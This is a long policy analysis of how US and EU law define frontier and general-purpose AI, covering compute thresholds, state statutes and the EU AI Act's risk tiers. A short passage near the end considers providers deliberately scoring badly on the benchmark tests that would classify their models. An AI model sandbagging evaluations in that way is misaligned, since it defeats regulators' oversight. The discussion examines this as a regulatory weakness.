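The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, with governments in mind. They rate AI in nine areas, including language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, vision and robotics. Each area has five levels, and the top level corresponds to full human ability. The OECD placed the leading language models of late 2024 at about Level 3 for language.

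The OECD rates AI in nine separate areas, which is more informative than a single verdict on AGI, and as an intergovernmental body it has less to gain from the result than an AI company does. Colorado's legislation already uses the OECD's earlier definition of an AI system, so the OECD's indicators seem more likely than DeepMind's levels to appear in a statute. A drafter who copied them would still have to decide which of the nine areas should count, and whether a system that reached Level 5 in language but Level 2 in robotics belonged in the legal category.

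## The training-compute threshold in United States law

Applying DeepMind's levels of AGI requires a benchmark that nobody has agreed on. American legislators who wanted to single out the most powerful AI models have mostly used training compute instead, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and call a general-purpose model above it a "frontier model".

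Legislators are worried about what a model can do. They use training compute, an input, as a proxy for capability because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the training compute of an ordinary language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations for each parameter and token.

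Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25, operations.

| Invented model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 400 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| Same model, more text | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Small distilled model | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |

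The large model crosses the line at about 42 trillion tokens. Nothing special happens to its abilities at that point.

A distilled model is a small model trained on the outputs of a bigger one. It can gain much of the bigger model's ability with less than 1% of the threshold amount of compute.

Some real models are also far below the threshold. Many developers now build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

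### A placeholder from 2023

The training-compute threshold entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order made companies report to the government on "dual-use foundation models" and defined these in two ways. The first definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing serious risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The second covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

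The order required the Commerce Department to write its own technical conditions and update them regularly. The order's numbers were to apply only until the department did so, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls them a placeholder. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already borrowed the numbers.

An official reason for choosing 10^26 is hard to find. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, says that American and European regulators adopted different thresholds without explaining either. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions and points out that no model on the market had crossed the line in 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model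 at the time, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, or about a fifth of the threshold. Officials may have wanted to hear about the next generation of models without burdening companies that were already selling one.

Other federal rules of the period set thresholds at different levels, so they don't suggest that 10^26 operations is a natural boundary of danger. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025, since rescinded, used 10^26 to decide which models' weights (their trained parameters) needed an export licence. The Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI, which took effect the same month, prohibits certain deals involving systems above 10^25 and requires companies to notify the department about some deals above 10^23. The US government was therefore using thresholds a thousandfold apart at the same time. The difference is defensible because an investment rule and a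 reporting rule have different purposes, but for the same reason it is odd for a state to adopt one of the numbers without explaining why it suits the state's purpose.

### California's two attempts

California's first bill, SB 1047, defined the models it covered in two quite different ways during 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that someone could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the performance test would have covered models trained with fewer and fewer operations.

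The final version dropped that test and added a cost floor, so that a model needed to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. The floor made no difference at first, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, however, it would have exempted some models above the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that in a few months the legislature had gone from guarding against a definition that covered too little to guarding against one that covered too much.

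Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same number. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 53 replaces the cost floor with a revenue test, which reserves the heaviest duties for frontier developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some lighter duties.

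SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information, which helps reconcile the governor's signature with his earlier veto. A badly placed threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that restricts what companies may build. The legislature also conceded the governor's point in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

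Under SB 53, developers must add the compute for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification to that of the first training run. Suppose a company releases the 7.2 × 10^25 model from the table and then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.02 × 10^26, so the model now counts as a frontier model.

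### New York and Illinois copy California

New York initially wrote its own definition. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from models of that size, if the distillation cost at least $5 million. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, legislators probably added this provision because of DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 had alarmed American policymakers.

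When Hochul signed the bill, she complained that it put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. They removed the cost floor and the distillation clause.

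| Measure | Compute line | Other tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final version (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million; separate line for fine-tuned models | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, including later training | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
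| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million; some distilled models also covered | Amended before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Signed in July 2026 |

New York copied California's law closely. SB 53 opens by declaring that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens by declaring the same of New York. But New York left out California's finding that models behind the frontier may also turn out to be dangerous, so its findings don't show that California's legislators had doubts about the definition they wrote.

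Illinois followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template", to which Illinois added mandatory outside audits. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the definition of a frontier model nearly word for word.

A good argument for this uniformity is that a developer can do one calculation for all three states, but it also repeats any mistake in the number in all three. Copying can also preserve a definition that its source has abandoned. An Arizona bill, HB 4098, used the RAISE Act's original tests for compute, cost and distillation, and New York has since dropped two of them.

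### How many models are over the line

No model exceeded the threshold when the executive order came out. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* calculated that the largest model would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. The first model to pass it in Epoch AI's records was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025.

That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly others would follow:

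| Scenario | Models over 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: an investment boom | About 80 | 528 |

These counts include only notable, publicly announced models with their own new training run. If a developer makes five products by further training one base model, Epoch counts them as one model, though a statute might treat each as a separate model.

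The actual count has been much lower so far. According to CSIS, Epoch was tracking only three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Part of the explanation is that developers changed how they train models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how new techniques in late 2024 made post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut compute for the earlier stage about tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI used them on a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was still better at coding and search.

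The rest of the explanation is that many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, except for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computing they use to answer. In September 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, although it reported that compute for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year. The count of three is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

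Maldonado cites the projection of over 200 models as a sign that the definition will soon cover far more than its drafters intended. The worry is reasonable, but counting models overstates it. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and each company needs only one safety framework for all its frontier models. If eight companies had trained all 200 models, they would need eight frameworks in total.

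### What the number misses

Critics mostly object that compute is a poor guide to danger, and distillation is their clearest example. Under SB 53, the most natural reading is that a distilled model has only the compute of its own training run. Epoch AI raises the question of whether the larger model's compute should count too. For the small model in the first table, the answer decides whether it is a frontier model. Suppose the large model trained on 50 trillion tokens wrote all of the small model's training text:

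| What counts | Total for the small model |
|---|---|
| Its own training run | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Plus the larger model's work in writing the text | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Plus the training of the larger model | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Only the last total exceeds the threshold. Counting that way would also classify many harmless products as frontier models, because developers routinely use large models to produce training data for small ones. New York's abandoned clause tried to avoid this by naming distillation and setting a minimum cost. CSIS thinks legislators may have dropped the clause because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that it would miss.

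More generally, if better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, a fixed threshold will miss models that it would once have caught. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that abilities that first appear in leading models are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", including in open models that run on a personal computer.

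Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem before replying, and they generally do better with more time. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the 400-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer and a hundred times as many on a 100,000-token one. With the longer answer, it might solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but its legal category would be the same.

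These objections are correct, and GPT-5 illustrates them well, since it probably took less compute to train than a worse model. But the objections don't show that another measure would work better.

### The case for counting anyway

A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. With a capability test, it might find out only after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is also a single number that doesn't depend on which tasks an examiner picks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that people generally consider compute harder to manipulate than the alternatives and more closely tied to performance than the number of parameters or the amount of training data.

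A compute threshold can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. If new abilities usually appear first in models from the companies with the biggest training runs, the government can use the threshold to decide where to look first. The threshold is much less useful once those abilities have spread to small models that anyone can download. That gap is tolerable in a rule that makes a few leading companies explain how they handle new risks, but not in one meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

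Training compute is easy to verify mainly for the developer, and outsiders have a harder time. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based method of estimating compute on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's mid-2025 table put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, but a year later CSIS reported it as one of three models above the threshold. The same table put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold.

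SB 53's transparency reports must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, and the agencies that receive them can require additional information, which could include training compute. Even then, a company that had wrongly concluded it was below the threshold would presumably not file a statement at all.

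### Would a developer stop just short?

Bond issuers worked to get investment-grade ratings, and Tesla kept its system at Level 2. An AI developer could similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay just below the 10^26 threshold.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise this possibility but give no example of a company doing it. They fear that developers would stop training early and release models that were more error-prone and biased. They also mention that the rules could steer developers towards designs that need less compute. The second concern seems more realistic, because customers would notice a worse model, and a company that wanted to avoid the law would more likely build a smaller model or use a more efficient method.

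The timing of GPT-5's release does not fit an attempt to avoid the threshold. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, after the executive order had been revoked and before Newsom signed SB 53. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was under pressure from rivals and could improve a smaller model faster. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

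The incentive to avoid the current laws is also fairly weak. The California legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law requires them to do more reliably what they were already doing. Keeping one model just under the threshold would not exempt OpenAI from needing a framework if it had another model above it. It would, however, take the smaller model out of the framework's compulsory scope and make incident reports about it optional, since SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models. The incentive would grow if a state attached a more burdensome duty, such as a licence or a delay before release, to the same threshold.

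If companies did start keeping their training compute just below the threshold, outsiders might not notice. Economists could study behaviour around the investment-grade line because every bond's ratings were public. But nobody can look for a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations while estimates of training compute are wrong by a factor of two.

### Who can move the number

Each of the three states has written 10^26 into its statute, so only its legislature can change it. This approach is less flexible than the executive order, which left the number to the Commerce Department, and the final version of SB 1047, which would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027.

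SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. An analysis for the California Assembly describes this as offering "guidance". The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as the act's purposes allow.

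These criteria favour keeping a compute line, though the criterion on outside verification gives the department a reason to recommend that companies disclose their figures. It is harder to decide whether to raise or lower the line. The department's task is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest training runs reach 10^28 operations, that is a reason to raise the line so that it still covers only a few models. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may soon be able to do what worried legislators in 2025. If California raised the line to 10^27, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would leave the category without having become any safer.

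New York's review starts in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both can only result in recommendations to the legislature. New York's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules to implement the act. It could probably make a rule on how companies should count the compute behind synthetic training data, but it could not replace 10^26 with another number, because a regulation generally cannot override a definition in a statute.

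The three definitions match today because New York and Illinois copied California's text, but nothing in the laws will keep them the same. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations in 2027, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would stop being a frontier model there but remain one in New York and Illinois.

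## The European Union's risk tiers and its systemic-risk category

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also sets a threshold for training compute, at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Legislators added the threshold during the negotiations, along with a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act's original scheme sorts AI systems into tiers by what people use them for, regardless of how capable they are.

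### From a German pyramid to the final Act

In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules, and those at the highest would face a complete or partial ban. A few months later the European Commission considered only two classes, high-risk applications and everything else, but its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had several tiers.

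The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law, lists the proposal's tiers as "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risk. The Commission's widely copied diagram puts minimal risk underneath, and the final Act broadly kept this arrangement:

| Tier in the diagram | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work | Ban |
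| High | Filtering job applications, assessing credit, safety parts of medical devices | Risk management, data quality checks, documentation, human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No mandatory requirements for the system |

Gil Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that the pyramid diagram misdescribes the law. "Limited risk" isn't really a tier, because the transparency duties apply alongside the duties of other tiers. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a machine. The diagram also leaves out systems that are used in a sensitive area but pose no significant risk, even though some duties apply to them. Gil Gasiola would replace the pyramid with a series of yes-or-no questions.

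In this case, the Commission drew a scale to describe a law, rather than basing the law on a scale. A company that relied on the scale could miss a legal duty.

### One system through the test

Take an invented program that ranks applicants for jobs at a supermarket chain. Its developer, whom the Act calls the provider, would have to answer roughly these questions:

1. Is it an AI system? Yes, since it learned from past applications how to rank new ones.
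2. Does the Act ban it? Not for ranking CVs. If it also inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply.
3. Is it a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an independent check under EU product law? No. This is the first route to high risk in Article 6.
4. Does its purpose appear in Annex III? Yes. The annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, policing and credit. Under employment it names systems intended to filter applications and evaluate candidates.
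5. Does an exception apply? Article 6 excuses systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Converting every CV to the same layout might qualify. Ranking the applicants would not, because the exception never covers a system that profiles people.

The program is therefore high-risk. The answer to the fourth question depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Like the design intent behind SAE's driving levels, this gives the provider influence over its own classification. But because the European definition counts advertising as evidence of intent, a company can't easily sell a program to recruiters while stating in the manual that it isn't for recruitment.

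The provider also decides whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, and it must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

The best argument for tiers is that they keep duties proportionate to risk. The Act's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's and is very broad, so identical duties for all AI systems would burden a spam filter as heavily as a program that decides who gets a loan. As Gil Gasiola points out, EU legislation must be proportionate, and the tiers make such a broad definition defensible.

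A system's tier can be hard to predict, even though a company can look up its intended use before building anything. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps businesses adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The sample was not representative and legislators later changed the text, but they also added the exceptions, which require more judgment. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules that summer, partly because the guidance was late.

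### A model with no particular purpose

The 2021 proposal had no clear place for a model that can write poems, debug software and rank job applicants. Annex III classified systems by intended purpose, and the developer of such a model may not have a specific one in mind. Unless the developer named a sensitive use, the model would fall outside the high-risk tier.

The duties would then fall on someone else. If a small company bought access to the model and built the supermarket's hiring program on it, that company would be the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. The model's developer could have examined the data but would have had no duty to do so.

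Some dangers also are not tied to any use on the list. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its customers work in education or banking, and a provider would not list making weapons as an intended purpose in the manual.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, tried to solve this within the tiers. Its December 2022 position would have applied high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, and a later measure would have set the details. A provider could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and a disclaimer soon looked like a weak safeguard for a product that millions of people were using for all kinds of tasks.

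Parliament's position of June 2023 instead gave developers of "foundation models" duties that applied regardless of how the model was used. The final Act is closer to this approach. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to europeansources.info. The European Parliament summarizes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

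Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, though free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, under which developers set their own risk tiers.

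The new chapter does not fully solve the problem of purpose. If the supermarket's personnel manager skips the hiring program and pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot, the supermarket may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) spells out these duties. But the developer has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough, so part of the Council's exemption survived.

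### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the "most advanced" general-purpose models.

This definition compares models with each other and sets no absolute level of danger. Some models will always be the most advanced, even if all models are harmless. A model can also leave the category without changing, because more advanced ones are released. A relative definition makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the most advanced models, where new risks appear first. It makes much less sense for a model that could help a terrorist, because that model doesn't become safer when someone releases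 a better one.

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it also mentions a model's reach. A mediocre model could therefore also be a concern if half of Europe's offices used it.

Since nobody can apply a phrase like "most advanced" directly, the Act adds a number and a procedure:

- Presumption: if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.
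- Notification: the provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
- Rebuttal: the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the category.
- Designation: the Commission can add a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Later ones cover benchmark results and the number of users.
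- Reassessment: a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Under the preamble, computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the European threshold. On that reading, a small distilled model far below California's threshold could exceed the European one if a much larger model wrote its training text.

GPT-4 had already passed the European threshold of 10^25 before the EU adopted it, whereas no model initially reached the American one. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold. They can't all be among the most advanced, so the presumption now covers some models that don't meet the definition it is meant to approximate. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the providers of those models must contest the classification case by case.

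Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

### How general is general-purpose?

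Only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose.

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a different rule of thumb. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. These tests are easy to apply, but they don't measure how general or competent a model is.

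The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had asked outside experts for something closer to the definition. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started from 14 cognitive abilities and chose four as most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

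In their method, a language model first uses a written rubric to rate how much of each ability is needed to answer each of more than 16,000 test questions. Testers then put the questions to the AI model they are assessing. To measure its reasoning at level 3, for example, they look only at questions that demand level 3 reasoning and no more than level 3 of any other ability. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

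Burden and colleagues would like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 100,000 could answer a level 5 question. Researchers can't recruit enough people to check the level 5 figure, so Burden and colleagues propose extrapolating from easier questions.

They applied the scale to 15 models. The average scores of five of them show how much depends on where a regulator puts the line:

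| Model | Average level | General-purpose if the line is 3.5? | If it is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 14-billion-parameter model | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The kind of average used made little difference, because most of these models were about equally good at everything. The choice of threshold had a large effect, and the researchers deliberately left it to the regulator. They write that a threshold of 4 seems to capture the models that experts consider truly general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. But by their own figures, GPT-4o falls just below 4, while a much smaller distilled model passes.

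A threshold of 4 would also exclude GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first version of ChatGPT. Parliament surely had ChatGPT in mind when it wrote rules for such models. A regulator who adopted the scale with that threshold would shrink the law's scope considerably, even though the scale may well measure ability better than a count of operations.

### A formula for "high-impact capabilities"

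A companion study tackled the systemic-risk definition itself. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The result was a formula, in which each benchmark score runs from 0 to 1:

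Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator would pick a reference model, and any model that scored at least as well would count as having high-impact capabilities. The researchers used GPT-4o as an example. It scored 0.99, and eight of the other 32 models scored higher. To save money, testing could end early for weak models. For example, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

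This follows the Act's definition much more closely than a count of operations does, and the two methods can disagree in both directions. The compute figures below use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter and token, with the sizes that the developers published:

| Model | Benchmark score | At or above GPT-4o? | Training compute | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
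| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 1.11 | Yes | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 0.52 | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the ranking barely changed when they removed a benchmark or added random noise. This suggests that the overall order is reliable, but a small change in score can still move a model near the threshold into or out of the category. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just short of GPT-4o. Four more correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have put it in the category.

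They call their results a proof of concept, and the table of scores has some obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. The table gives Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 73% on the hardest mathematics, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such errors do little harm in a research report, but in a legal test the first would have exempted one of the most capable models on the list.

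A company might also deliberately score badly on the tests. The researchers think reputation would discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. They add that providers should not train on the test questions, and that the regulator's result should prevail if it is higher than the provider's. Reputation seems the weakest of these protections, because a company can lose little by doing badly on an old public test if its customers judge it on newer ones. HumanEval, for example, was possibly already too easy by May 2025 to show differences between the leading models.

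For that reason Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. EU procedure is poorly suited to that schedule. If the Commission made each revision by delegated act, Parliament and the Council would have three months to object and could extend that to six, so a threshold could be due for replacement on the day it took effect.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted either method. Both studies carry a notice that they do not represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings to inform "ongoing policy and regulatory work", and its experts commented on the 2025 guidelines, but the guidelines rely on compute.

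### Who can revise the categories

The Commission has much more power over the European categories than any American agency has over the 10^26 threshold:

| Part of the law | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| Uses listed in Annex III | Commission, within the eight existing areas | Delegated act |
| Exceptions for low-risk systems in those areas | Commission | Delegated act |
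| The 10^25 line and the Annex XIII criteria | Commission | Delegated act |
| Definition of "high-impact capabilities" | Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| Rules of thumb for general-purpose models | Commission | Guidelines, which don't bind the courts |
| Technical detail of the high-risk duties | European standards bodies | Harmonised standards |

Delegated acts are a reasonable compromise between speed and accountability. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt them. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. They did not change the 10^25 threshold when they amended the Act in July 2026, so raising it is now up to the Commission.

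Standards bodies help define what the Act's requirements mean in practice. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without specifying what is appropriate for a program that ranks job applicants. A harmonised standard would specify how to measure and document accuracy, and a provider who followed it would gain the usual presumption of conformity. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but few will want to. Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the assessment themselves, so they will also check their own work mainly against the standard.

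The private committees can't change the law on their own, because a standard creates the presumption only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, much as an American agency must approve a particular edition. If the committees don't produce a suitable standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead.

### Late standards and the changes of 2026

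In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They were late. In its 2026 regulation the European Union said that the missing standards, together with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, would make the high-risk rules too costly to apply on time. It therefore moved the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
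|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Delays at CEN and CENELEC helped postpone the law, although neither body has the power to postpone one. Leaving the details to private bodies creates this risk largely regardless of whether their standards are good. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

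The National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendments as a general pause. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and some of the changes concern scope.

The most important of these narrows the first route to high risk. A "safety component" is now a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift doesn't count, unless a fault in it could injure passengers. Under the preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose, but the failure test limits how much the provider can gain by understating its product's role in safety.

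Machinery has moved from the Act's main scheme to its own product law. The Commission must use a delegated act to add matching AI requirements to that law, which must apply by August 2028.

From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for these purposes, as well as any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. The developer of an image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by prohibiting such use in the manual. The legislators could have applied the same test to other dangerous uses of general-purpose systems, but they kept the test of intended purpose for hiring, credit and policing.

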